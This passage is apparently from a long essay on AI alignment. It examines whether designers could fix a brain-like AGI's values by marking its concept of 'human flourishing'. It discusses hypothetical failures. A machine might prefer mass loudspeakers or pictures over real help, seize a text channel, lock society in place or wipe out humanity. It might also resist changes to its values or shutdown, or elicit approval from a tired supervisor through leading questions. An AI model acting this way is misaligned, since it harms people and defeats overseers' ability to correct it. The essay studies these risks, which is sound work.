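Byrnes's plan needs a target that the machine's world model treats as a single unit, but a definition usually evokes a thought with several parts. A reader of his series suggested replacing "human flourishing" with the total subjective utility of all sentient beings, weighted by how conscious each one is. Byrnes liked the aim but considered the proposed replacement a complicated thought with several steps.

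Composite targets cause trouble in his model because a thought's valence is a weighted average of the valences of its parts. Suppose the designers record the activity for "a life free from pain", find three units, for "life", "free" and "pain", and give each a valence of 9. If the units are weighted equally, the thought scores 9, as intended. But if "full" and "boredom" have valences of 0, "a life full of pain" scores 6 and "a life full of boredom" scores 3, so the machine would prefer the life full of pain.

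Changing the valences could fix this example, but no set of valences would fix every example. "Machines serving people" and "people serving machines" have the same parts, so if the machine attends equally to each part, the formula gives both thoughts the same score whatever the valences are. A single unit can represent the arrangement as well as the parts. A machine with a unit for slavery, for instance, could dislike slavery without disliking people, machines or service.

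Reverse dictionaries suggest a way around the problem. The designers could use the definition only to find a unit, then attach the valence to that unit rather than to the parts of the definition. This works only if the machine already has a unit for the concept, as language models seem to have for crepes. The machine probably has one for flourishing, because people use that word. It is much less likely to have one for consciousness-weighted utility.

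The designers might create the missing unit by giving the definition a name and using that name until the machine treats it as one thing. People often learn concepts this way. For example, English speakers had no single word for glee at another person's misfortune, so they borrowed "Schadenfreude" from German, and most of them now use it without recalling its definition. A brain-like machine would presumably learn in a similar way. The designers would then have to test the new unit as carefully as any other, because it would reflect how the machine had interpreted their definition.

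Even a single unit may have the wrong connections. Someone who often uses the term "coherent extrapolated volition", meaning what a wiser and better informed humanity would want, may well have one unit for it. But Byrnes mainly associates the term with philosophy posts, and he couldn't say whether a particular scene, such as a street market or a school play, is an example of it. A machine with similar associations might value the philosophy posts instead of what that wiser humanity would want.

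The two limits weaken the case for careful definitions. Adding conditions to a definition makes it more exact, but also more composite and closer to other careful definitions in the machine's world model. Byrnes suspects that a target is harder to install the more complicated the sentence describing it is and the fewer vivid examples it has.

The reader who proposed the utility formula disagreed about which phrase was simpler. The reader argued that ordinary English depends on its speakers' life experience, and that it may be impossible to define even "woman" in a way they would all accept. A target that someone could in principle write down mathematically would avoid this problem. Byrnes answered that people manage without rigorous definitions. Someone in debt can find the thought of being out of debt very appealing and make effective plans to get there, and he expects the motivations of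 future machines to work in much the same way. He may be right that vague goals can drive effective plans, but those plans might not be the ones the designers had in mind.

### Dictionaries that lead in circles

A definition is useful only to someone who understands the words in it. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese with nothing but a dictionary written in Chinese. Looking up one meaningless symbol would only lead to others. Harnad considers this difficult but perhaps possible for someone who already speaks another language, since people have deciphered ancient scripts in a similar way. He thinks it would be impossible for someone with no first language.

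He proposes that some words have to get their meaning from the senses. To call something a horse, a learner must be able to detect the features that distinguish horses from everything they might be confused with, such as mules and donkeys. Other words can then get their meaning from combinations of these words. Somebody who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from a description alone.

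Few words need this treatment. *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues, 2014) treats four English dictionaries as networks, with an arrow from each word in a definition to the word being defined. A reader can learn a new word from the dictionary if they already know every word in its definition. They get stuck only when unknown words define each other in a loop. A set of known words is therefore enough to learn the rest of the dictionary if and only if it includes at least one word from every loop.

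To find the smallest such set, the researchers removed every word that no definition uses, and repeated this until no such words remained. They called what was left the kernel, then looked for the fewest words in it whose removal would break all the loops.

| Dictionary | Words defined | Kernel | Smallest set found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
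| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 |
| Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 |

In each case one or two percent of the words would be enough. The figures for the two larger dictionaries may be slightly above the minimum, which is extremely hard to compute. The researchers also used only the first meaning of each word and ignored grammar, so these are estimates of how a dictionary's definitions depend on one another more than of what a learner needs. Harnad also cautions in *Language Writ Large* (2024) that lexicographers write dictionaries for adults, who bring a great deal of knowledge to each definition.

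Byrnes's machine would watch videos and perhaps move about in a robot body, so it could learn words like "horse" from experience. Value words are less straightforward. A dictionary might define "flourishing" as doing well, "well" as in a good way, "good" as bringing benefit, and "benefit" as something that does good. These definitions are circular, so the machine has to learn at least one of the words in some other way. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues suggest that people might learn "misfortune" from examples or, more probably, from a definition in simpler words. If the word is learned from examples, someone has to choose them based on what they think is bad for people. If the designers define flourishing in terms of goodness, they therefore have to locate "goodness", which is even more general.

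Language models seem to have learned a great deal without Harnad's detectors, since most of their training material is text. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill explain this by arguing that a concept gets most of its meaning from its relations to other concepts. Nobody has seen a prime number or justice, and people learn what those words mean largely from how they connect to other words. The results on reverse dictionaries largely support this view, with colour and texture as the main exceptions. In a 2022 poll of people who work on language processing, about half agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

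The relations between concepts may still not determine which things in the world they are about. Philosophers were working on that question long before language models existed.

### Gödel, water and elms

On the descriptive view of reference, a word refers to whatever fits the description that speakers associate with it. "The moon" refers to the moon because speakers think of it as, say, the large pale body that circles the Earth, and only the moon fits that description. This view would suit the designers because if they found the right description inside the machine, they would know what its word referred to.

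Saul Kripke attacked the descriptive view in lectures that he published as a book in 1980. Most people who have heard of the logician Kurt Gödel know only that he proved arithmetic incomplete. Kripke imagines that a man called Schmidt did the work and that Gödel stole the manuscript. On the descriptive view, these people are talking about Schmidt when they say "Gödel", because Schmidt fits their description. But it seems clear that they are talking about Gödel and have a false belief about him. Kripke suggests that a name refers through a chain of speakers. Somebody gives a baby a name, other people pick it up, and each intends to use it for the same person as the speaker they heard it from.

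David Lewis and Frederick Kroon developed the main reply, which is to include the chain in the description. Speakers also think of Gödel as the person at the start of the chain that brought them his name, and Schmidt doesn't fit that description. This technically saves the descriptive view, but it is less plausible as an account of what a child is thinking. It also does little to help anyone recognise Gödel from the description, since you could know that he is at the start of the chain and still not be able to pick him out of a photograph.

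In Hilary Putnam's thought experiment, a planet called Twin Earth has a clear liquid in its rivers and taps that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ instead of H₂O. Before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, a speaker on Earth and a speaker on Twin Earth had the same beliefs about the liquid, but Putnam argues that the Earth speaker's "water" referred to H₂O and the other speaker's referred to XYZ. When chemists on Earth later found H₂O in the rivers, they discovered something about water rather than giving the word a new meaning.

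Defenders of descriptions can answer that both speakers think of water as the clear, drinkable liquid *around here*. Because "here" is a different place on each planet, the same description picks out different liquids. David Chalmers has developed a more elaborate version, in which a word has one kind of meaning that the two speakers share and another that depends on their surroundings.

The two sides disagree about what belongs to the meaning of a word, but on both views what the word refers to depends on something outside the speaker. This limits what the designers can learn from interpretability. Suppose they trained two identical machines, one on each planet, and the machines ended up with the same units and connections. The designers could not tell from the units alone that one machine's "water" refers to H₂O and the other's to XYZ. They would also have to know where each machine had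 learned the word.

Putnam adds that what a speaker's word refers to can depend on other speakers. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, and may believe the same things about both. If such a person points at an elm and says "That's a beech", they have still said something false, because they use "beech" for whatever the experts call a beech.

### Words a machine learns from people

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that if a word's reference depends on its history, language models might inherit that reference. They compare ants that happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand with a student, Luke, who texts the same sentence. Luke knows of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano only from one short, mistaken article. He has still said something false about Peano, whereas the ants' pattern isn't about anybody.

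Luke has never met Peano and couldn't tell him from Gödel. His one belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead. On Mandelkern and Linzen's account, he differs from the ants because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. A language model's training text comes from the same community, so each name in it already has a history, and the text is not just strings of symbols.

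They also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen that responds to his brainwaves. If Izzy learned to chat fluently and wrote about Peano, most people would accept that he was referring to Peano. So isolation from the world doesn't by itself prevent reference.

Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a language model belongs to a speech community, and whether it can intend, even minimally, to use words as the community does. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that it can't. In their example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Her listeners can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, and naturally take her to mean that. But most people would judge that what she said is false, because she meant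 the animal. Her intention determines which kind of bat she was talking about. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that without such intentions nothing determines what a word refers to, and they don't think that deferring to other speakers can do so either.

Others look for reference in a system's internal states as well as its output. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) argues that some language models have states that refer, especially after training on human feedback, and that they need neither a body nor pictures to have them. According to *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), the argument requires that a state carry information about something in the world and that the system's history have selected the state *because* it carries that information.

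A brain-like AGI would probably meet all these requirements more easily than a chatbot, because it would perceive things, make plans and have something much more like intentions. If it learned "human flourishing" from people, its phrase might well refer to human flourishing.

That would help the designers less than it seems to. Suppose that Luke admires Peano, believes he proved arithmetic incomplete, and decides to send flowers to his grave. He looks up where the man who proved arithmetic incomplete is buried, and the flowers go to Gödel. Luke's word "Peano" still refers to Peano, but he used his description to find the grave. Byrnes's machine also acts on its description, since it scores a plan by how strongly the thought of that plan activates its concept of flourishing, which depends on what the machine associates with flourishing. People might be entitled to call the result a mistake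 because of the history of the machine's word, but that history wouldn't prevent the mistake.

History could affect behaviour if the machine treated other people's use of the word as evidence about its target. Someone who wants to save the elms in a park but can't recognise one will ask a forester. A machine that valued flourishing in the same way would try to find out where its own idea of flourishing was wrong. Setting a high valence on a bundle of associations doesn't produce this attitude, so the designers would have to add it separately. They would also need to decide whom the machine should consult, since no profession can identify a good life the way foresters identify elms.

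### Whether "good" works like "water"

Kripke's and Putnam's best examples are names and words for substances, and value words may behave differently. The oldest reason to suspect so is G. E. Moore's open question argument, published in 1903. Suppose somebody defines "good" as "pleasant". A person who understands both words can still ask, "I know this is pleasant, but is it good?", whereas nobody who understands the words would ask, "I know he's a bachelor, but is he unmarried?" Moore thought that a question like the first could be asked about any definition of goodness in other terms, and concluded that goodness isn't the same thing as pleasure or anything else that such a definition could name.

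The standard reply comes from Twin Earth. After chemists had discovered hydrogen and oxygen, someone who understood the word "water" could still have wondered whether water was a compound of the two. The question was open, although the answer was yes. Two concepts can therefore refer to the same thing even if nobody can tell this by thinking about them.

This is a good answer about goodness, but it doesn't help the designers much, because Byrnes's plan attaches valence to concepts. Even if flourishing consists of health, friendship and self-direction, a machine could have one unit for flourishing and others for those three, and setting a valence on one unit wouldn't automatically set it on the rest. So if people can read the designers' definition and still sensibly ask whether someone who meets it is flourishing, that open question is a useful warning that the definition and the name probably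 lead to different units.

In the late 1980s Richard Boyd and other philosophers proposed that "good", like "water", refers to whatever property has guided people's use of the word over time. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons answered with a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth. They suppose that people's use of "good" on Earth has been guided by what brings the most benefit overall. People on Moral Twin Earth also use the word to praise and recommend things, but their use has been guided by a set of duties that hold even when breaking them would bring more benefit.

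Suppose travellers from the two planets discuss a dam that would protect forty houses and flood one farm against the farmer's will. The Earth traveller calls the dam good and the other denies it. If "good" worked like "water", they would be talking about different properties, and both could be right, just as someone who finds H₂O in an Earth river doesn't contradict someone who finds XYZ in a Twin Earth river. But the travellers seem to disagree about whether to build the dam. Horgan and Timmons conclude that the history of a moral word doesn't fix what it refers to in the way that the history of "water" does.

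Boyd's defenders can reply that people may disagree about what to *do* even if they mean different things by their words. One traveller wants the dam and the other doesn't, and that might be their whole disagreement. This explains quite well why the travellers seem to be quarrelling. But defenders who give this reply also concede that what the travellers have in common is the use of "good" to recommend things, and a machine might learn to imitate that use without sharing anybody's standards.

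This debate would change how one describes a machine that goes wrong. Suppose a machine applies "flourishing" to a well-fed population that never makes a decision. If the word works like "water", the machine has probably made a mistake about flourishing that more knowledge could reveal. If Horgan and Timmons are right, the machine may have all the facts right and disagree with its designers about how people should live. "Flourishing" presumably falls between the two cases, because it includes both health, which doctors make discoveries about, and a judgement about which lives are good.

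### Categories that different learners might share

"Water" could refer to H₂O before anyone had heard of hydrogen because the stuff in rivers is mostly one substance. Speakers could have different ideas of it and still pick out the same thing. If flourishing were a similarly natural category, small faults in a name or definition would matter much less, since a machine that started from a slightly wrong one would still tend to arrive at the same concept.

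Wentworth, whose idea of redirecting a network's goal is similar to Byrnes's plan, thinks that many categories are natural in roughly this sense. In his view, an abstraction is natural largely because the world contains the same information about it in many places. His example is daytime. If you measure bright light outside your house, you can be fairly confident that it is also bright outside your office at that moment. "Daytime" names what all those measurements have in common. A learner could discover it without most of them, so people, machines and perhaps aliens should arrive at the same concept.

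He expects an advanced AI to have some concepts that people lack but could understand. Similarly, someone from a desert tribe may have no concept of snow but would soon acquire one after seeing some.

Language models provide some evidence that learners converge. Xu and colleagues (2025) compared Llama 3 70B with 66 other models. Models that found the right word for more than 70 percent of the descriptions had similar patterns of relations between concepts, while those that scored below 50 percent differed from these models and from each other. Models whose patterns were more like Llama 3 70B's also tended to do better on other tests of language and reasoning (a correlation of 0.83). But all these models learned from human-written text, much of it probably the same, so they may have converged on human ways of dividing up the world rather than on divisions that any learner would find.

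That might be good enough for the designers, since they want the human concept. The natural version of the hypothesis would matter more for a machine that learned mainly from cameras and its own experience, as a brain-like AGI might.

Byrnes has several doubts about Wentworth's programme. He first understood it as an attempt to describe the world as objects in three-dimensional space, and couldn't see how honesty, the efficiency of a solar cell or daytime would fit. Wentworth replied that his abstractions needn't have a location, and that daytime was a good example of one. This seems a fair answer about daytime, but it is less clear what the many independent measurements of honesty would be.

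Another doubt applies specifically to values. Byrnes imagines that someone knocks on his door and asks permission to create "ems", computer emulations of human brains, which he has never heard of. To decide whether he cares about their welfare, he would look for analogies, perhaps read some philosophy, and above all notice which ways of thinking about ems set off his innate feelings of concern. If he is right, whether an em's life can go well in a way that matters to him depends partly on those reactions, and a learner without them couldn't find the answer by observing ems more closely. Wentworth weakly expects that whatever generates human values is a natural unit, separable from the rest of human reasoning, so that a machine could model it without sharing the reactions. Neither view has much direct evidence.

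Byrnes sees some hope in comparing whole world models. Designers might build a reference model that people can read, or use an existing one such as Cyc, a large collection of common-sense facts that people entered by hand. They would then try to match its entries to units in the AI's world model by their patterns of connections. He expects the match to be imprecise, with some items on each side left unmatched. But computers can learn to translate between two languages without example translations, partly by matching the relations among words in each. He takes this as a hint that parts of two world models with the same structure probably describe the same thing.

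Such a match would locate flourishing by its place among thousands of other concepts, which is far more information than a name or a one-line definition provides. It would be most reliable for concepts with many distinctive connections. Flourishing has many connections, but thriving, happiness, welfare and success share most of them, so a fuzzy match could easily return any of these instead.

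## What an agent would pursue with a concept found this way

A machine that valued welfare or success instead of flourishing might behave well for years, because the same schools and clinics serve all three. The mistake would start to matter once the machine found a plan that did much more for its own target than for flourishing. How soon that happens depends on how the machine scores plans and how many it can consider.

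### When talk becomes cheap

In Byrnes's simple model, a thought's valence is a weighted sum of the valences of its parts, with weights that add up to 1. If the activity that the designers marked as flourishing also includes some activity for talk about flourishing, then talk gets a valence too. Suppose nine tenths of the marked activity is for flourishing itself and one tenth is for talk about it. If the machine expects a plan to produce an amount $F$ of flourishing and an amount $T$ of talk, the plan's score is

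$S = 0.9F + 0.1T$

The table applies this to four plans that cost £1 million each, with made-up amounts.

| Plan | Flourishing | Talk about it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clinic | 50 | 5 | 45.5 |
| A lecture tour on the good life | 2 | 40 | 5.8 |
| A car park | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Loudspeakers with synthetic voices, once these are cheap | 0 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

The machine ranks the first three plans as its designers would, so a test with plans like these would not reveal any difference between them. But the machine gives a higher score to a warehouse of loudspeakers than to twenty clinics.

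In general, the machine chooses talk over flourishing whenever the money needed for one unit of flourishing could buy more than nine units of talk. A cleaner vector raises this threshold but doesn't remove it. If talk made up only a hundredth of the target, the threshold would be 99, and the loudspeakers would still score 100 to the clinic's 50 or so.

The example assumes that amounts count. In a strict weighted average they don't, so ten thousand speeches score no higher than one. The machine would then choose the clinic as long as flourishing made up more than a ninth of its thought of the clinic. But it would also have no reason to build a second clinic, so a useful machine would have to take account of amounts somehow.

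It also assumes that enough talk can make up for a complete lack of flourishing. Byrnes discusses a similar problem for a machine with several thought assessors, and thinks adding up their scores is probably a bad idea because an enormous score on one could outweigh terrible scores on the others. He would give each score strongly diminishing returns, or perhaps require a minimum on each. If talk stopped counting after 100 units, the loudspeakers would score only 10 and the clinic would win. Milder diminishing returns might not be enough. If each amount were replaced by its square root, the loudspeakers would still win by 10 to 6.6.

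Either remedy requires the designers to have already separated talk from flourishing, in which case they could just remove the talk. Applying diminishing returns to the total score wouldn't help, because the machine would still rank the plans in the same order, at least when it is sure what each plan will do.

The other assumptions are about the machine's circumstances. They are that synthetic speech activates the units for talk roughly as strongly as a person speaking does, that talk becomes cheap much faster than clinics do, and that nobody can stop the machine in time. The second is quite plausible, since a clinic needs nurses and a building and a recording needs neither.

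### Filling the text channel

Steiner's scheme, in which the machine tries to make the world match a typed description such as "human values satisfied", has a similar weakness. A commenter objected that a machine rewarded for receiving the right text would get the most reward by taking control of whatever supplies the text.

Steiner agreed this was a serious problem and attributed it to the part of the training that uses scenes paired with descriptions. The most accurate way to predict those descriptions is to model the physical process that produces them, somebody typing at a keyboard. A machine that had learned to do this might treat filling a text channel with the sentence "Human values are highly satisfied" as achieving its goal.

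He thought the rest of the training would counteract this. The machine also learns to compress sentences and scenes into the same space without anyone pairing them, so it has to rely on patterns that language and the world share. When a machine has filled its own text channel, people wouldn't ordinarily write that human values are satisfied. They would write something like "The AI is just sitting there", or that a swarm of nanomachines was protecting the channel. So the scene should end up far from the goal in the shared space.

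This reply helps because it separates the text in the channel from what somebody would write about the whole scene, but the scheme still needs the paired descriptions. Steiner also noticed that with unlimited computing power, the unpaired training would find the link between the text and its physical channel too. He hadn't worked out whether that mattered.

Byrnes's labelled videos resemble the paired half of Steiner's training. If a program labels every moment when somebody says "human flourishing", the best predictor of the labels is a detector for the phrase. The underlying world model has learned from everything else in the videos, so better concepts are available, but training on the labels alone doesn't favour them.

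### A world full of pictures

One of Byrnes's readers worried that a machine that maximised happiness might cover the world with pictures of happy people, because it is likely to associate such pictures with happiness. The reader suggested making the machine represent the world as objects in three-dimensional space, so that programmers could refer to those objects directly. The machine then wouldn't confuse a person with a photograph, which is a flat sheet with ink on it.

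The reader admitted that such a machine probably wouldn't count emulated brains as people unless somebody programmed it to. It might also have trouble distinguishing things that differ in ways other than shape, such as a delighted wedding guest and an actor playing one.

The machine could want pictures of flourishing people even if it knew they were only pictures. Byrnes's moon-lover knows that a poster isn't the moon and still wants one, because the thought of the poster contains the moon. In the same way, even if the designers found exactly the right concept of flourishing, the thought of a billion photographs of contented families would get some of that concept's valence. A person with a few moon posters is harmless, partly because they also want other things, such as dinner and friends. The machine's other desires would be comparatively weak, because the plan deliberately makes flourishing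 far more important to it than anything else.

The machine will prefer people to pictures only if it scores the thought of a flourishing family much higher than the thought of the family's photograph. The weighted average doesn't guarantee this, just as it didn't guarantee that the clinic would score higher than the wire. The thought of helping the family find a better flat also includes leases, deposits and a van, so flourishing may be a smaller part of that thought than of the thought of the photograph.

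### Optimising the right concept

Even if the designers have found the right concept and words and pictures add nothing to a plan's score, Byrnes still expects trouble, because the machine's concept of flourishing is a loose bundle of associations and no possible future would fit all of them perfectly. A powerful machine would look for the future that fits best, and that future might be strange.

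Searching harder can make this worse. Suppose a plan's fit to the concept is its real worth plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves of equal width. On average, half of the best-fitting plan's lead over a typical plan then comes from error. The outcome can be much worse if a few plans have enormous errors, as the loudspeakers did. A machine that considers ten plans will probably miss all such plans, but one that considers a billion will probably find one and choose it.

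Byrnes gives several examples of what might best fit the concept. The machine might take over the world and stop society from ever changing again, because any change would make people's lives look less like its present idea of flourishing. It might also interfere with transhumans, people who have altered themselves with technology, because their lives may not match "human flourishing" very well, even if they are delighted with them. Byrnes accepts that this could happen and has no remedy.

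In his oddest example, the machine wipes out humanity and runs an endless modified version of *The Sims*, a computer game about simulated households. He thinks the game would match flourishing badly, but that anything the machine could do with real people might match it even worse. Suppose the concept consists of ten equally important associations, each scored from 0 to 1. Real people fall ill and quarrel, so the best society the machine can build scores 0.6 on each, or 6 in total. The game scores 0 on three associations that need living bodies and 1 on the other seven, so it wins with 7. Most people would require the people in a future to be real before considering anything else about it, but a sum of associations includes no such requirement.

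Byrnes doesn't predict that any of this will happen. He is cautiously optimistic that such a machine wouldn't torture people, but thinks it might wipe them out or might bring about a rather wonderful future. Researchers disagree about how obvious a failure of this kind would be. Some expect human extinction, while others expect philosophical mistakes or a good future that falls far short of what was possible. Byrnes leans towards thinking the failure would be obvious, though he says he has no crisp argument for this.

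### A concept that changes

The machine's concept may also change after the designers have marked it. A frozen assessor is a fixed set of connections from units in the world model to a score. As the machine learns, it may come to use those units to represent other things. A unit that responded to thriving families might come to respond to thriving businesses, then to their output, and the connection would give the same high score throughout. In Byrnes's extreme version, the assessor ends up responding to something completely random, and the machine fills the galaxy with paperclips.

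Even if the units keep roughly the same function, new situations can separate associations that used to go together. Byrnes gives the example of persuading an unhappy religious fundamentalist to give up their faith, which fits some of what people mean by help and conflicts with the rest. New technology could produce much stranger cases that nobody has written about.

A person in that position would think about the case from several angles and notice how each one felt. Byrnes doesn't know what the machine would do. It might settle on a preference more or less at random. It might dislike every option and do nothing. Or it might replace its confused old concept with several better ones that have no valence, and stop caring.

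Byrnes thinks people underestimate this problem because of an illusion. For a person, "flourishing" is partly a synonym for "good". When someone asks whether life in an unfamiliar society would count as flourishing, you consider whether it seems good to you, so your concept seems to extend well to new cases. A machine without human social instincts can rely only on the associations it has already learned.

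One objection is that language models' judgments about unfamiliar cases already closely resemble people's. Byrnes replied that the models were trained on a great deal of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so those cases aren't really unfamiliar. He said a truly new case would be as foreign as the modern world would be to an ancient Egyptian. A reader responded that the Egyptian would probably be appalled by modern morality, including the neglect of the sun god Ra, so it isn't clear that people extend their values to new worlds very well either. Byrnes conceded that he might have been thinking about the illusion somewhat wrongly.

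He is more hopeful about detecting such cases than about resolving them. A fairly simple monitor might detect when the machine's preferences were breaking down and give the current plan a negative valence. A machine that then did nothing would be safe in most jobs, though not if it were flying a burning aeroplane. But if it hesitated over everything, its programmers would probably make it less cautious until it was useful, which might leave it not cautious enough. The monitor could instead pause the machine and ask people to judge the plan, but they would have to understand the machine's thoughts quickly and often.

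The machine's other values can change too. It learns to value useful habits, and nothing in the code marks those habits as mere means. After years of running clinics, the machine might reflect on its life and decide that it really loves administration. Byrnes hopes that flourishing would keep the highest valence.

### Whether the machine would deceive itself

In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes argues that an agent that wants people to flourish wouldn't choose to just make itself believe that they do, even though that could take much less work. The agent he describes learns to predict the world, itself, and how rewarding things will be. Such an agent could foresee the effects of tampering with its own beliefs.

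The agent would use its present values to judge a plan to tamper with its own beliefs. Such a plan would score badly because people wouldn't be flourishing, even though the agent would believe they were. For the same reason, the agent wouldn't make itself believe that "human flourishing" is another name for hydrogen, although hydrogen is abundant and the goal would then seem easy to meet.

The argument is convincing for deliberate self-deception if the agent treats people going without help as a reason against the plan, as it had to with the wire.

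An agent might also deceive itself without planning to. People who fear bad news from a doctor often put off the appointment. Byrnes's machine drops thoughts with low valence, so it might drop the thought that a clinic is failing before investigating whether that's true. After many such omissions, it could believe its work is going much better than it is, without ever having chosen to believe that.

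The machine also has to recognise the new belief as false. Suppose it comes across a theory on which people in a pleasant, permanent sleep are flourishing. Adopting the theory would look like learning about flourishing rather than tampering, and the machine might judge the evidence for it generously.

The argument also applies when the target is wrong, as with the paper moon. The machine with the loudspeakers wouldn't want its designers to change what it values. Byrnes compares this with a man halfway through a long campaign for nuclear disarmament who turns down a drug that would make him content with the world as it is. Byrnes considers this tendency very strong but not inevitable, since people often welcome changes in their desires as they get older.

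### Values that people learn through words

The case for optimism starts with people, who seem to get many of their own values through language. Beren Millidge gives a speculative account of this in *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), arguing that values like honesty and justice are mainly concepts people learn from their culture and are only loosely tied to innate drives such as hunger.

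On his account, a child constantly hears people discuss and judge behaviour, and learns concepts that help predict what they will say. The culture has already grouped these concepts and associated them with words like "good" and "right", which have a strong positive valence. The child also gets praise for being honest and disapproval for lying. The brain can then learn fairly easily to treat honesty as rewarding in itself, and over time the child forms habits of thinking honestly.

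If Millidge is right, Byrnes's plan is more natural than it looks, because it is a faster version of what parents and teachers do. An AI that learned from material similar to what people learn from should form concepts similar to theirs. Millidge also expects values to become easier to target as systems grow, since larger systems have better concepts and people can explain in words why they gave a reward.

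Recent experiments give his view some support, though they used language models rather than brain-like agents. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on artificial documents about how the models were meant to behave, then gave them the usual training in good behaviour. Two models with identical later training could adopt different values, depending on which principles the documents had described. The method also substantially reduced harmful behaviour when the models worked as agents.

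OpenAI had less success in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*. It trained one model on documents about well-behaved AI and another on documents about badly behaved AI. The two models behaved differently in tests that resembled the documents, but the difference largely disappeared in more realistic conversations and agent tasks. OpenAI presents these as early results and remains hopeful about other versions of the method. Together, the two studies suggest that words can shape a model's values but don't reliably do so.

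Byrnes replies to Millidge that people absorb their culture because innate drives make them want to. In particular, they copy the habits and preferences of people they admire. He agrees that culture has led people to values their ancestors never had, but thinks these values still draw on innate feelings such as compassion or spite. For example, no movement has formed around whether trees have an even number of leaves. If this is right, a child who learns the word "kindness" already has innate feelings to connect it to, which a machine without social instincts lacks.

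Another reason for caution is that a machine that learned its values from words could have them changed by words it heard after its designers had finished. Millidge himself says that valence spreads between concepts that the brain represents as similar, and that hearing two things mentioned together makes their representations more similar. He thinks most propaganda works this way. Suppose flourishing has a valence of 10 and a brand of vitamin drink gets a share of it equal to their similarity. An advertising campaign that raised the similarity from 0.1 to 0.6 would raise the drink's valence from 1 to 6, without giving the machine any evidence that the drink did anyone good.

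### Whether rough aim is enough

The concept may not need to be exactly right. Millidge describes three possible worlds. In the first, the margin for error is wide, and an AI whose values differ somewhat from people's still cooperates with them and mostly gives them what they want. In the second, the margin is thin, so developers have to choose training data carefully, watch the system closely and limit its abilities. In the third, any mismatch is fatal.

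He thinks alignment would be hopeless in the third of these worlds, because no two people share exactly the same concepts and humanity has no single set of values to match. He took the behaviour of language models in 2023 as mild evidence that we live in one of the first two, but warned that the models weren't yet full agents with a reason to seek power. A rough aim is enough for Byrnes too, since he doesn't expect his plan to bring about the best possible future.

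People can live alongside others whose idea of a good life differs from theirs, partly because nobody can impose their own idea on everyone. A neighbour who thinks that flourishing means getting up at five and swimming in cold water is no danger to anyone, but he might be if he could force everyone to do the same. The margin for error therefore depends on the machine's power as well as its values, so an error that is harmless in an assistant could be disastrous in a machine that ruled over people.

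### Accepting correction as a modest target

Designers could also choose a less ambitious target, such as accepting correction. Herd doesn't trust current language models to understand flourishing in every context, but he thinks they adequately understand an instruction to make sure that a particular team can shut them down for adjustments. A machine with this goal wouldn't need a perfect concept of flourishing, because people could fix its mistakes as they appeared. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, has argued that a machine with such a goal could even improve the goal over time, since trying to be helpful would include correcting whatever made it less helpful.

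A sentence like Herd's is easy to give to an agent built on a language model. The designers of a brain-like AGI would face the first-person problem again when they looked for the activity for "I am accepting correction". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, doubts that a powerful agent with goals for the future would let people switch it off, because that would stop it from achieving those goals. Byrnes thinks an agent could care about both the future and staying correctable, but he isn't confident that it would keep caring about both.

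Accepting correction is also an abstract concept with unclear cases. For example, it is unclear what the machine should do if its supervisor is drunk, confused or dead, or whether an answer counts if the machine asked a leading question. Byrnes doubts that errors about such cases would correct themselves. If the machine's idea of what people want had drifted towards whatever they say when it asks them, it could check its understanding by asking, "You're happy with how I'm doing this, aren't you?", and a tired supervisor would say yes without revealing the error.
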